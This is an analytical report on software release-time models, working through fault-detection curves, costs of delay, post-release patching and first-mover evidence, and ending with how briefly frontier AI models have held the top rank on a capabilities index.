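# Competitive pressure and the cost of delay in software release decisions

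## The release decision before competition is counted

The software release problem is deciding when a company should stop testing a program and release it to customers. Testing costs money for as long as it continues, but stopping leaves faults in the program, and a field fault, one found only after release, usually costs more to repair than it would have during testing. Operations researchers have treated this as a cost-minimisation problem since the late 1970s, and much of the later work extends one short calculation from that time. The calculation concerns a seller with no rivals, whose customers do not mind waiting.

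For most software, the aim is the lowest expected total cost, and a program can reach that point with faults still in it. In life-critical software, however, reliability matters most, and the tester's job is to reach a required level of it, as Anglin (1998) points out in *The Optimum Software Release Problem*.

### How testing uses up faults

Early in a test, faults are plentiful and almost any use of the program turns one up. Later the same hour of work finds fewer, because fewer remain. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, turned this into a model, which Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, derives step by step. Let N(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t, counted from the start of testing, and let a be the number expected in the program at the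 outset. In any short interval, the number of new finds is proportional to the number of faults still undetected:

N′(t) = b[a − N(t)]

The constant b is the detection rate. With no faults found at time zero, the solution is the fault-detection curve:

N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

A hypothetical program has a = 34 faults and a detection rate of b = 0.06, so testing finds about 6 per cent of the remaining faults in each unit of time, which could be a day or a week. All results for it are this report's own calculations from the formulas. The first ten units of testing find about 15.3 faults. The ten units from time 50 to time 60 cost the same but find about 0.76.

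### The least-cost release time

Okumoto and Goel (1979), in *Optimum release time for software systems*, put prices on the curve; a journal version followed in 1980. If the product goes to customers at time t and stays in use until time T, the expected cost is

C(t) = c1·t + c2·N(t) + c3·[N(T) − N(t)]

Here c1 is the cost of testing per unit of time, c2 the cost of repairing a fault during testing, and c3 the cost of repairing one after release. (Papers in this field number the three costs in different orders.) The bracket in the last term is the number of faults that customers are expected to encounter over the product's life. The formula assigns no cost to a fault that nobody encounters before the product is retired, or to harm to users that the seller does not pay for.

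Waiting a little longer changes the total in two ways. It adds c1 in testing, and it moves some faults from the expensive column to the cheap one, saving c3 − c2 on each. Differentiating gives

C′(t) = c1 − (c3 − c2)·N′(t)

and the cost is lowest where this equals zero:

(c3 − c2)·N′(t) = c1

In words, testing should go on until the faults it finds per unit of time save only as much as the testing costs. Because N′(t) falls steadily, there is one such point at most, and it is a minimum. Putting in N′(t) = ab·e^(−bt) and solving for t gives

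t* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c3 − c2)/c1]

In the running example, let c1 = 1, c2 = 5 and c3 = 30. Then ab = 2.04, the saving per fault is 25, and their product is 51. The release time is ln(51)/0.06, or about 65.5 units. The expected number of faults left is 34/51, or about 0.67. At that point testing finds 0.04 faults per unit of time, or one every 25 units, and those 25 units of testing cost as much as finding the fault saves.

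The table shows the cost of other release times, for a product life long enough that customers would eventually meet every remaining fault.

| Release time | Faults left | Testing | Repairs in testing | Repairs after release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 0 | 0 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| 30 | 5.62 | 30 | 141.9 | 168.6 | 340.5 |
| 50 | 1.69 | 50 | 161.5 | 50.8 | 262.3 |
| 65.5 | 0.67 | 65.5 | 166.7 | 20.0 | 252.2 |
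| 80 | 0.28 | 80 | 168.6 | 8.4 | 257.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 100 | 169.6 | 2.5 | 272.1 |

Shipping with no testing costs four times the minimum. Near the minimum, though, the total cost changes little. A seller who ships at 50 instead of 65.5 pays only about 4 per cent more, but leaves two and a half times as many faults in the product. A little outside pressure would therefore be enough to make the earlier date the better one.

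The number of faults left at the optimum, c1/[b(c3 − c2)], does not depend on a. A program that starts with 68 faults needs about 77 units of testing instead of 65.5, but is released with the same 0.67 faults.

If ab(c3 − c2) is no larger than c1, even the first unit of testing saves no more than it costs, so the cheapest course is to release at once. If t* is later than T, the product's useful life ends before the optimal amount of testing is complete. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, a 2009 summary of Goel and Okumoto's trade-off, says that the solution then favours not using the system.

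Okumoto and Goel offered a second rule for sellers who must promise a level of reliability: keep testing until the program's chance of running for a stated time without failure reaches a target. The two rules can give quite different dates. At the least-cost release time of 65.5, the example program has about a 74 per cent chance of running for its first ten units of use without a failure. To raise that to 95 per cent, the seller would have to test until about time 95, at a total cost about 6 per cent above the minimum.

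### How far to trust the date

*Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) lists the assumptions behind models of this kind. Testers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and the repair takes negligible time, always works, and never introduces a new fault. The detection rate depends only on how many faults remain. Farr's list for the Goel and Okumoto model adds that testers use the program much as customers will, and that all faults are equally easy to find and equally severe.

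That last assumption is hard to believe. Under it, a spelling mistake on a screen counts the same as a flaw that destroys a customer's records. Errors also differ in how easy they are to find. Farr remarks, in discussing another method, that late in development the easy errors are gone and the remaining ones are very subtle. If so, detection slows down more than the curve implies, and a manager who fits the curve to early results will underestimate how many errors remain.

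Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, checked how the formula performs during testing, when a manager has only the data so far. They took a published record of 397 faults and assumed that a repair cost $100 during testing and $15,000 after release, and that testing cost $20 per unit of time. They refitted the curve every 500 time units. Under the formula, release was first optimal at time 30,500, but in hindsight the cheapest time was 79,397. A manager who released at 30,500 would have paid $2.32 million, 1.208 times the lowest possible cost. Waiting until 51,000 would have brought the cost within 0.3 per cent of the minimum.

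This is one data set, with prices the authors chose for illustration, and they counted only the faults that testers eventually found. Still, the release at 30,500 came much too early without any pressure from a rival or an impatient customer. An undertested product is therefore not enough to show that competition hurried its maker, who may have followed a sensible rule with little data.

The other weak point is the cost of a field fault. Testing before release is worthwhile only if c3 is higher than c2 (in the example, by more than about 0.49). Huang and Lyu, relying on work by the software engineer Barry Boehm, say that a repair in operation usually costs an order of magnitude more than one in testing. Boehm and Basili's *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* gives a better-known figure, that a repair after delivery often costs 100 times as much as one during requirements and design. That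 figure cannot serve as an estimate of c3 against c2, because the program may not exist yet at that stage.

The evidence for such ratios is weaker than their fame suggests. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced the citations and found that nearly all of them led to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related works. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that the effort to resolve an issue did not rise consistently or substantially when developers dealt with it in a later phase. All 171 projects used one development method, the Team Software Process, which is promoted by the employer of two of the authors. Effort is also narrower than c3, which can include the expense of getting a repair out to every customer. Menzies and colleagues also review a 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel,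 in which patching software in the field cost far more than fixing it in system test. This comparison is the relevant one for the release decision, but the report describes one company thirty years ago.

For many products, c3 seems to exceed c2, by a factor that varies widely. The release time depends on the logarithm of the difference between them, which reduces the effect of this variation but doesn't remove it. The example program should be released at about 50 units if c3 is 15 instead of 30, and at about 88 if c3 is 100.

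### Customers who will not wait, and a rival

In the formula so far, each unit of delay costs the seller only c1, the price of one more unit of testing. But customers may buy another product while they wait, or decide not to buy one at all. This pressure was familiar by the 1990s. Anglin, drawing on the reliability engineer John Musa and his co-authors, wrote that other products were overtaking new ones in capability or cost sooner than before. The cost of delay is what a seller loses in sales, customers or market share for each further unit of time before release. Adding it to c1 makes the release time earlier.

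When a rival is also choosing a release date, each seller's best date depends on the date it expects from the other, so minimizing a single cost curve can't give the best date for both. Researchers have studied this problem as a release game since the 1990s, and *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (2020) corrects that work.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For example, where everyone drives on the right, no single driver does better by moving to the left. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, since a player who expects rock will play paper. The equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, giving each option equal probability. Choosing at random with stated probabilities is called a mixed strategy. For a software seller, this means drawing the release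 time from a probability distribution.

Both pressures give a seller reasons to depart from the 65.5 units in the example. Do these pressures explain the undertested releases that companies have made, or would poor estimates and ordinary cost-cutting have produced many of them anyway? Do results about two sellers of conventional software also hold for frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable of the day?

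## Adding the cost of delay to the calculation

Researchers have mainly added the cost of delay to the basic cost formula as either a penalty for missing a promised date or a loss of market opportunity that grows the longer the seller waits. The two approaches rest on different assumptions about customers, which affect the release date.

### A penalty for missing a promised date

Koch and Kubat introduced a penalty for late release in 1983, according to Nagaraju and Fiondella. Kapur and Garg tied it to a scheduled delivery date, which management sets or the developer agrees with the user, as *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) recounts. A common choice is a fixed charge for each unit of time past that date. Tanaka, Yamada and Ichimori (1995), in *Optimal Software Testing-Effort Allocation Policies Based on Optimal Release Problem with Delivery-Delay*,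 for instance, made the penalty proportional to the delay. If Ts is the scheduled date and p the charge per unit of time, the seller's cost gains the term

0 if t ≤ Ts, and p·(t − Ts) if t > Ts

One more unit of testing costs c1 until Ts and c1 + p after that. The example program used earlier has 34 initial faults and a detection rate of 0.06, with costs of 1 per unit of testing, 5 per repair in testing and 30 per field fault. If p = 4, each unit of testing after Ts costs 5. Testing is worth continuing until time 65.5 when a unit costs 1, but only until 38.7 when it costs 5.

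If the contract sets the delivery date at time 80, the seller ships at 65.5 and the penalty has no effect. If the date is 50, the seller ships on that date with 1.69 faults left, because another unit of testing is worth more than the 1 it costs before the date but less than the 5 it costs afterward. If the date is 30, the seller deliberately ships late, at 38.7, with 3.33 faults left, and pays about 35 in penalties.

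This form suits software made to order, where the customer has already committed to the purchase, gains nothing from early delivery, and claims the same compensation for each late day. It suits an open market poorly because customers there have signed no contract and can leave before any announced date.

The 2015 paper also mentions Yun and Bai's proposal to treat the length of a product's life as random. A competing product, or a better one from the same developer, can end that life early. Competition then enters the calculation through T, the date when the product goes out of use, rather than through a price on delay.

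### A constant cost of delay

Suppose instead that the seller loses the same amount, d, for every unit of time before release, starting from the first day of testing. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* points out that a cost of delay can simply go into the cost of testing per unit of time. The total becomes

C(t) = (c1 + d)·t + c2·N(t) + c3·[N(T) − N(t)]

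and it is lowest where

(c3 − c2)·N′(t) = c1 + d

In the basic model, N′(t) is b times the number of faults still in the program. Dividing both sides by b(c3 − c2) therefore gives the number left at release:

faults left = (c1 + d)/[b(c3 − c2)]

The release time is

t* = (1/b)·ln[ab(c3 − c2)/(c1 + d)]

In the example, b(c3 − c2) is 1.5, so the program ships with (1 + d)/1.5 faults. The table gives the results for four values of d. Its last column shows what the seller would pay by ignoring the cost of delay and testing until 65.5.

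| d | Release time | Faults left | Testing and repairs | Loss from delay | Total | Total if released at 65.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5 | 0.67 | 252.2 | 0 | 252.2 | 252.2 |
| 1 | 54.0 | 1.33 | 257.3 | 54.0 | 311.3 | 317.7 |
| 4 | 38.7 | 3.33 | 292.0 | 154.8 | 446.9 | 514.3 |
| 9 | 27.2 | 6.67 | 363.8 | 244.4 | 608.2 | 842.0 |

A cost of delay equal to the cost of testing is enough to double the number of faults that customers receive. At d = 1, the seller saves only about 2 per cent by shipping at 54.0 instead of 65.5. But at d = 9, a seller who ignored delay would pay 38 per cent more than necessary.

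Each doubling of c1 + d doubles the number of faults left at release and shortens testing by ln(2)/b, or about 11.6 units of time. As in the basic formula, the number of faults left does not depend on the initial number. Once d reaches 50, the seller does best to release without testing.

The costs c1 and d appear in the formula only as a sum. A seller with expensive testers and patient customers will therefore choose the same release date as one with cheap testers and impatient customers, if the sums are equal. An outsider who knows only the release date and the number of faults can't tell which of the two costs led the seller to release sooner.

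*Optimal Software Development*, which models how a team should divide its effort between building and debugging, similarly concludes that it may be better to release early with more errors when competition is strong. The paper adds that a manager may then do better to underestimate the cost of errors to the developer than to overestimate it.

### A loss that grows faster as time passes

A constant d implies that the tenth week of delay costs no more than the first. Most models of market opportunity assume otherwise. Saxena, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, trace the usual assumption to a 2003 paper by Jiang and Sarkar: the loss rises with the release date, and rises faster the later that date is. They take the specific formula from later work by Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob. With g(R) for the total loss from releasing at time R,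 it is

g(R) = m·R²

where m sets the size of the loss. One more unit of delay then costs g′(R) = 2mR, and twice the delay costs four times as much.

Under this formula, almost no customers mind a short wait, their patience then runs out steadily, and the loss has no upper limit. But a seller cannot lose more than the whole market, so the formula is usable only for release dates at which the calculated loss is smaller than the whole market.

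The best date satisfies the condition for a constant cost of delay, with g′(R) in place of d. If m = 0.05, the example program ships at about 39.0 with 3.3 faults left. This is almost the same result as with d = 4, because only the slope of the loss at the release date matters, and that slope is 3.9. But unlike with a constant d, the number of faults left at release rises with the initial number. A program that starts with 68 faults ships at about 47.8 with 3.9 left. It needs more testing, and by then each further unit of delay costs more, so the seller stops with more faults remaining.

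The assumption of an accelerating loss also rules out markets where the loss is steepest at the start and then levels off. This happens if some customers will wait for as long as it takes, while others, worth V in total, give up at a rate of 12 per cent of those remaining per unit of time. In the example, if V = 700, the seller should test until about time 65, at a total cost of 952, because releasing at once would cost 1,020. If V = 800, testing until 65 costs 1,052, so the seller should release at once with all 34 faults. A modest rise in V thus moves the best date from 65 straight to zero. By time 65 nearly all the impatient customers have gone, so they no longer give the seller a reason to hurry. With a quadratic loss, the best date instead moves gradually as m changes.

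### Releasing first and testing afterwards

In the calculation so far, testing ends on the day of release, but a seller that can send repairs over the internet can continue testing afterwards. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang explain that developing a patch costs about the same however many customers install it, so a vendor has reason to release a buggier product early and repair it later, when the market is larger.

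Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, treat the release date and the end of testing as two separate choices. Their model extends Jiang and Sarkar's, which showed the benefit of separating the dates only in a numerical example. Testing starts at P, development ends at Q, release comes at R and testing stops at S. Let n(t) be the number of faults in the program at time t. Between Q and R, testers find faults at a rate of λ per remaining fault. After release, customers also find faults, at a rate of ρ per remaining fault, so the combined rate is λ + ρ. Roy and Bagchi expect ρ to be smaller than λ because customers are less efficient than testers at finding faults.

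The total cost is

E = E_d + v(S − P) + w·[ρ/(λ + ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)] + w·n(S) + g(R)

E_d is the cost of development, which is assumed to be fixed. Testing costs v per unit of time, including repair of the faults that testers find. Each fault that a customer finds costs the seller w, which includes the repair and the damage to the seller's reputation and sales. The third term covers the faults that customers find while testing continues. Customers find ρ/(λ + ρ) of the total, and testers find the rest. The fourth term adds w for every fault left when testing ends, on the assumption that customers will eventually find it. The last term is the loss from late release.

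Choosing S to minimise this cost gives the first condition:

n(S) = v/(λw)

At the end of testing, testers find λ·n(S) faults per unit of time, and each fault found saves the seller w. They should stop when the saving per unit of time, w·λ·n(S), falls to v. The cost of delay does not appear in this condition because the product is already on sale.

The condition for R is

g′(R) = w·[λρ/(λ + ρ)]·[n(R) − n(S)]

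The left side is the cost of holding the product back for one more unit of time. The right side is the saving from doing so, allowing for the loss of customers' help in finding faults. Combining the two conditions gives the number of faults in the product on the day of release:

n(R) = v/(λw) + g′(R)·(λ + ρ)/(λρw)

The cost of delay therefore raises the number of faults at release but does not affect the number at the end of testing. Roy and Bagchi call the latter a guaranteed reliability. The guarantee applies from the day testing stops, so customers who buy on the day of release do not have it.

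For the example program, set v = 1, w = 30, λ = 0.06 and ρ = 0.02, and let testing begin when development ends, with 34 faults. The number of faults left when testing ends is 1/(0.06 × 30), or about 0.56. If one unit of delay costs 4, the second term for n(R) is 4 × 0.08/(0.06 × 0.02 × 30), or about 8.89, so the product ships with about 9.44 faults. Testing reduces the faults from 34 to 9.44 by about time 21. After release, testers and customers together remove 8 per cent of the remaining faults per unit of time, leaving 0.56 at about time 57.

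| Cost of one unit of delay | Release | End of testing | Faults at release | Faults left at the end | Faults customers meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 61.9 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 56.8 | 9.44 | 0.56 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 8.4 | 53.5 | 20.56 | 0.56 | 5.56 |

If testing had to end at release, the same seller with a delay cost of 4 would ship at 41.7 with 2.78 faults. (This is later than the 38.7 in the earlier table because Roy and Bagchi include repairs during testing in v.) Allowing testing to continue after release lets the seller ship in about half the time and reduces the total cost from 292 to 226, but customers receive more than three times as many faults on the first day.

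The reason is the factor (λ + ρ)/ρ, which multiplies the cost of delay in the formula for n(R). It equals 4 here, so each unit of delay cost adds four times as many faults at release as it would without patching. The factor grows as customers become slower at finding faults. In this model, a fault that testers find before customers do costs the seller nothing extra, even if the product is already in use.

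Roy and Bagchi's example shows the same pattern. They start with 1,000 faults at the end of development, at time 5, and use a quadratic loss with m = 7, counted from that time. If testing must end at release, the best date is 23.62 and the cost is 6,465. If the dates can differ, the product ships at 16.68, testing continues until 34.69, and the cost falls by 29 per cent to 4,573. The number of faults at release then doubles from about 155 to 311, while the number left when testing ends falls from 155 to 25 (own calculation from their formulas).

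The number of faults that customers ever encounter also falls in that example, from about 155 to 107. In *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (2012), Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob report the same combination for custom-built enterprise software: an earlier release, more undetected bugs at release, fewer failures in the field and a lower total cost. Their results hold when the market opportunity cost is uncertain. They also find that a seller who plans to cut testing resources after release should release even earlier.

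The fall in field failures is less general than the other results, at least in Roy and Bagchi's model. Their two conditions imply that customers meet (v + g′(R))/(λw) faults in all, and the same expression gives the number when testing ends at release. If the cost of delay is constant, the two numbers are equal. For the example program with a delay cost of 4, both are 2.78. Customers gain only when the loss accelerates, because the earlier release then comes at a point where g′(R) is smaller. The case that patching protects customers therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the seller's loss.

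Late buyers are better off in either case. By time 41.7, when the seller with a single date would first ship, the program released at 21.3 has about 1.85 faults left instead of 2.78. Early buyers use a worse program before then, but they would otherwise have had no program at all.

### Damage that a patch cannot undo

All of this assumes that repairing a fault ends the harm it causes. In Roy and Bagchi's model, patches cost nothing, and a fault disappears as soon as someone discovers it. In practice, some customers install patches late or never. A patch can stop a program from destroying more records, but it doesn't restore those already lost.

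The model can include such damage if the seller pays for it. Suppose that each fault in the field does damage worth 1 per unit of time until someone finds it, as a slow leak of customer data might. With only customers looking, at a rate of 0.02, a fault survives for 50 units on average. The effect is the same as adding 50 to w, which rises from 30 to 80. With a delay cost of 4, the best release date then moves from 21.3 to 37.7, and the faults at release fall from 9.44 to 3.54. A seller who does not pay for the damage still ships at 21.3. (Harm to outsiders raises the same difficulty.)

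Roy and Bagchi recognise some of these limits. They say that w might be higher when the release is earlier, but they keep it constant because nobody knows precisely how it varies. They also describe a fuller calculation that would add users' costs to the seller's, including the harassment and lost business that bugs cause, and would give different release dates. They call this calculation interesting but difficult and do not attempt it.

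Such a calculation would not always favour a later release, because users also lose by waiting. Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Their finding applies to a seller without rivals, and a patch does little for damage that is immediate and irreversible. But for an office program whose faults mostly cause inconvenience, their finding is a good reason not to treat every early release as a failure.

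### The size of the loss

A seller who wants to use these models needs a figure for the cost of delay, but recent papers rarely offer one backed by evidence. Saxena and colleagues fitted their fault-detection curve to a published record of 328 faults over 19 weeks and estimated 571 faults in total. For the opportunity cost, they assumed m = 1. Under their model, the best time to release is at about 20.9 weeks, after testers have removed 405 faults. They tested how sensitive this date is to the rate at which customers find faults, but they did not vary m.

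*Optimal Decisions on Software Release and Post-Release Testing* (Kumar, Panwar and colleagues, 2021) takes much the same approach. It uses 56 weeks of fault data from the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent and sets m at $16 without giving a source. It says that past work has established the quadratic form, but cites none that measured it. Its best policy is to release after 9.6 weeks and continue testing until week 47.2. If testing must end at release, the best release date is week 48.4. Under the policy of releasing at 9.6 weeks, testers find about 40 faults before release, and customers eventually report about 73.

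That comparison depends a good deal on the assumed $16, which puts the loss from delay at about $1,500 for release at 9.6 weeks and about $37,400 for release at 48.4 weeks (own calculation). Kumar and colleagues chose their dates by a weighted score, with 60 per cent for reliability and 40 per cent for cost, so the recommendation also depends on those weights.

The number of faults that customers receive on the first day depends heavily on the guess for m, the one figure that nobody in these papers measured. Roy and Bagchi's example uses m = 7, taken from Jiang and Sarkar. Solving their equations again with m halved to 3.5 moves the release from 16.7 to 20.4, and the product ships with about 214 faults instead of 311. Doubling m to 14 moves the release to about 13.3, with about 434 faults (own calculations). In all three cases, testing still ends with 25 faults left.

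Nagaraju and Fiondella complain more broadly that most formulations of the optimal release problem are either unused or untested. Without an estimate of a particular product's cost of delay, the models cannot be used to calculate how much earlier it should ship.

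## Estimating what a late release loses

To estimate the cost of delay, a seller forecasts the profit from releasing on time and from releasing late, then subtracts the second from the first. Dividing the difference by the length of the delay gives d, the loss per unit of time. The seller will see only one of the two outcomes, so the estimate depends on an assumption about what customers do while they wait.

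### The same delay under different assumptions

Suppose a product released on time would earn 1 million a month in profit for 36 months, and the seller is six months late. If customers wait, every sale happens six months later. The seller still collects 36 million and loses only six months' interest on it, about 1.4 million at 8 per cent a year.

In many markets, however, sales end on a date the seller does not control, because a new generation of products makes the old one obsolete. Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, call the time available a window of opportunity, and cite packaged software, computer hardware and consumer electronics as examples of industries with one. If the window closes 36 months after the planned release, a seller who is six months late has 30 months of sales and loses 6 million. According to Kalay (1996), each month cut from development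 adds a month of sales, but this is true only if the closing date stays the same.

A late seller may also lose customers for good. Some will have learned to use a rival's product, stored their data in it or signed a contract, and switching would take time and money. Others choose the product that people around them already use. If the late seller sells a fifth less for the rest of the window, it earns 24 million instead of 36 million.

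The table adds two cases in which sales after an on-time release rise from zero to 2 million a month instead of staying steady. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Effect of the delay | Loss, out of 36 million |
|---|---|
| All sales move six months later | 1.4 million |
| Window fixed; the market grows on its own, and a late seller joins it at its current size | 1.0 million |
| Window fixed; sales are steady | 6.0 million |
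| Window fixed; the product's sales start to grow only when it is released | 11.0 million |
| Window fixed; sales are steady, but a fifth are lost for good | 12.0 million |

The late seller misses the six weakest months if the market grows on its own, but the six best months, at the end of the window, if growth starts at release. Growth can start at release when buyers copy one another. *Optimal Product Launch Times in a Duopoly* includes such an imitation effect, in which the experience of earlier buyers influences later ones.

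Earlier models assumed a quadratic loss without measuring it. In these cases, the loss is quadratic if the market grows steadily on its own, and a delay of R months loses (R²/36) million. But if growth starts at release, the first month of delay adds 1.97 million to the loss and the sixth adds 1.69 million, so the loss grows more slowly as the delay lengthens. A seller should therefore find out which kind of growth it faces before using the quadratic formula.

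The choice affects the release date. If a month of testing costs a quarter of a month's profit, the average monthly loss ranges from about 0.7 to 8 times the cost of testing. The example program from the earlier sections would ship with about 1.1 faults if the cost of delay were constant at 0.7, and with 6 if it were constant at 8.

### The claim that six months costs a third

Business writers often repeat that shipping a product six months late costs about a third of its profit. In Cohen and colleagues' version, companies lose 33 per cent of after-tax profit on average when they ship six months late, but only 3.5 per cent when they overspend by 50 per cent on development. Cohen and colleagues credit "a recent McKinsey study" but give no title, date or sample. Other writers attribute the figure to the product development consultant Donald Reinertsen. Cohen and colleagues cite his 1991 book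 with Smith, *Developing Products in Half the Time*, but for a different point.

These attributions do not show where the claim first appeared, or whether its figures came from company accounts or from a model. The words "on average" suggest measurement, but even a study of real companies would have needed some model of the missing sales, because nobody can observe what a late product would have earned if it had been released on time.

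If a 50 per cent overrun in development spending costs only 3.5 per cent of profit, planned spending was about 7 per cent of profit (own calculation), so the claim describes products that are cheap to develop compared with what they earn. For such products, a loss of a third of profit has to come mostly from lost sales or lower margins. If sales are steady and no customers are lost for good, a six-month delay loses a third of the sales in an 18-month window but only a tenth in a five-year one. In the three-year example, the loss reaches a third only because a fifth of sales never return. A seller who applies the claim to another product is relying on unknown assumptions about things like the length of the sales window and the share of customers lost.

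A better-documented estimate comes from the stock market. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* examines 101 firms around the dates when news of a delay became public. On average, the firms lost 5.25 per cent of their market value, or $119.3 million in 1991 dollars, beyond what would normally have been expected. This loss reflects investors' expectations, and part of it may come from doubts about a firm's engineers or managers rather than from lost sales of the delayed product. The average also covers only firms that missed an announced date, so it is of little use for estimating what a seller loses by choosing a later date before announcing one.

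### When the later product earns more

Delaying a release usually has some benefit. According to Cohen and colleagues, General Electric rushed out a refrigerator with a new type of compressor and had to recall and repair more than a million units. Their model weighs the value of a better product against the time lost in making it.

In its simplest form, a company with no existing product improves a new one at a constant speed k until it launches at time t. Its share of the market is then its performance, kt, divided by the sum of its own and its rival's performance, q. If the whole market is worth V per unit of time, the window closes at T, and the development team costs w per unit of time, the profit is

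V·[kt/(kt + q)]·(T − t) − w·t

Waiting raises the share in the square brackets but leaves less time to sell. In the paper's numerical example, V = 1, k = 0.2, q = 1, w = 0.01 and T = 10. The best launch time is about 3.6 (printed as 3.7 in the paper). Launching at time 1 would earn 44 per cent less than launching at the best time, while launching at time 5 would earn only 7 per cent less (own calculations). If the window is half as long, the best time falls to about 2.

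Cohen and colleagues find that taking longer is worthwhile when the market is large, when margins are high, and when the company has a good existing product that keeps earning in the meantime. It is most worthwhile against a rival of middling strength. Putting other values of q into their example gives a best launch time of about 1.8 against a very weak rival (q = 0.1), 4.5 against a stronger one (q = 10) and 2.5 against a very strong one (q = 100). Launching earlier makes sense against the weak rival because even a modest product wins most of the market, and against the very strong one because each improvement wins too little to cover the cost of the team for long.

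They also criticise a target that Hewlett-Packard used, the time until a product earns back its investment. Companies that minimise this time launch too early because they ignore the profit that a better product would earn afterwards.

None of this measures the cost of delay. The model holds the rival's performance fixed and assumes that the seller's own product improves by the same amount in every period, whereas testing finds fewer faults as it goes on. A software seller should count the sales that a more reliable product would gain, unless it has already included lost sales in the cost of a field fault.

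### What first place is worth

It is hard to forecast how much of the market a late seller loses for good. Marketing researchers have tried to estimate the loss by comparing products that entered a market first, second and third.

Urban, Carter and colleagues (1986), in *Market Share Rewards to Pioneering Brands*, studied 82 brands in 24 categories of frequently bought consumer goods, such as liquid detergent and freeze-dried coffee. In each category, interviewers asked at least 300 people which brand they had last bought and which they preferred. The team related each brand's share to its order of entry, allowing for preference, advertising and the years between entries, and tested the result on 47 more brands. According to Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, the second brand to enter could expect 71 per cent of the pioneer's share and the third 58 per cent.

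In a category with three brands, those ratios give the pioneer 43.6 per cent of the market and the second brand about 31 per cent. A seller that fell from first to second because of a delay would lose a little over a quarter of its sales. If no rival entered during the delay, the seller would keep its place in the order of entry.

But Urban and colleagues studied only brands that were still selling and had substantial advertising, so their data excluded pioneers that had failed. Much of the other evidence came from PIMS, a database in which a manager at each business reported whether it had been "one of the pioneers" in its market. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of 29 per cent, but the label was too broad, since 52 per cent of the businesses claimed it.

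Golder and Tellis used books and articles written as each market developed to find out which firm had really been first. In 36 product categories, 47 per cent of pioneers had failed, meaning the original brand was no longer on sale. Pioneers' average market share was 10 per cent, counting failures as zero, and 19 per cent among the survivors. Only 11 per cent of pioneers still led their markets. The choice of categories does not explain these results, since Golder and Tellis deliberately included some with famous pioneers.

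Some firms remembered as pioneers entered their markets later. Golder and Tellis found that Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite, which Urban and colleagues had treated as the first light beer. Golder and Tellis suspect that surveys often credit pioneers with the success of early leaders, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. Early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, and 53 per cent of them still led. That comparison makes late entry look somewhat better than it was, because a firm had to succeed before it could count as an early leader.

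A late entrant can win by offering something better. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Taster's Choice, which overtook Maxim, the first freeze-dried coffee, by finding a better position in the market. Golder and Tellis point out that when researchers using PIMS data controlled for differences in quality, price and advertising, the pioneers' advantage disappeared. Pioneers with large market shares may owe them more to good products than to entering early.

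For a release decision, the ratios of 71 and 58 per cent probably overstate what a seller loses by being overtaken, because they describe survivors and include advantages that come from other causes. Golder and Tellis's historical figures are limited too, since they measure market share, and a pioneer that failed may have made good money while it was alone. Their categories include personal computers and video games but no office software. Entrants were also usually years apart, while a software team is more often deciding about weeks or months. *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage*, which uses Urban and colleagues' data along with figures from a regional product launch, concludes that a pioneer's advantage grows with its time on the market. A lead of a few weeks should therefore be worth less than one of several years.

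### Switching and short leads among AI models

Leads among AI models have become short. In 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI counted how long each model had held first place on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then through June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks.

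The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "has changed hands 17 times", which suggests more turnover between companies than there was. One change was from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1, and the two models together kept the company in first place for 194 days (own calculation). Epoch AI also counted a change of leader whenever the top score rose, however slightly. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Epoch AI's table for its count puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.3 to 161.0, with margins of error of several points.

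A model that ranks first on an index does not necessarily gain customers. The most direct evidence on demand comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models through one connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model on OpenRouter rises quickly and settles within weeks. Some releases mainly attract new users, while others take users from competing models, and many applications use several models at once.

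OpenRouter has an interest in this picture, because its business depends on developers wanting more than one model. Its customers have also chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so they probably switch more readily than a company with a contract or someone whose past conversations are stored in a chat application.

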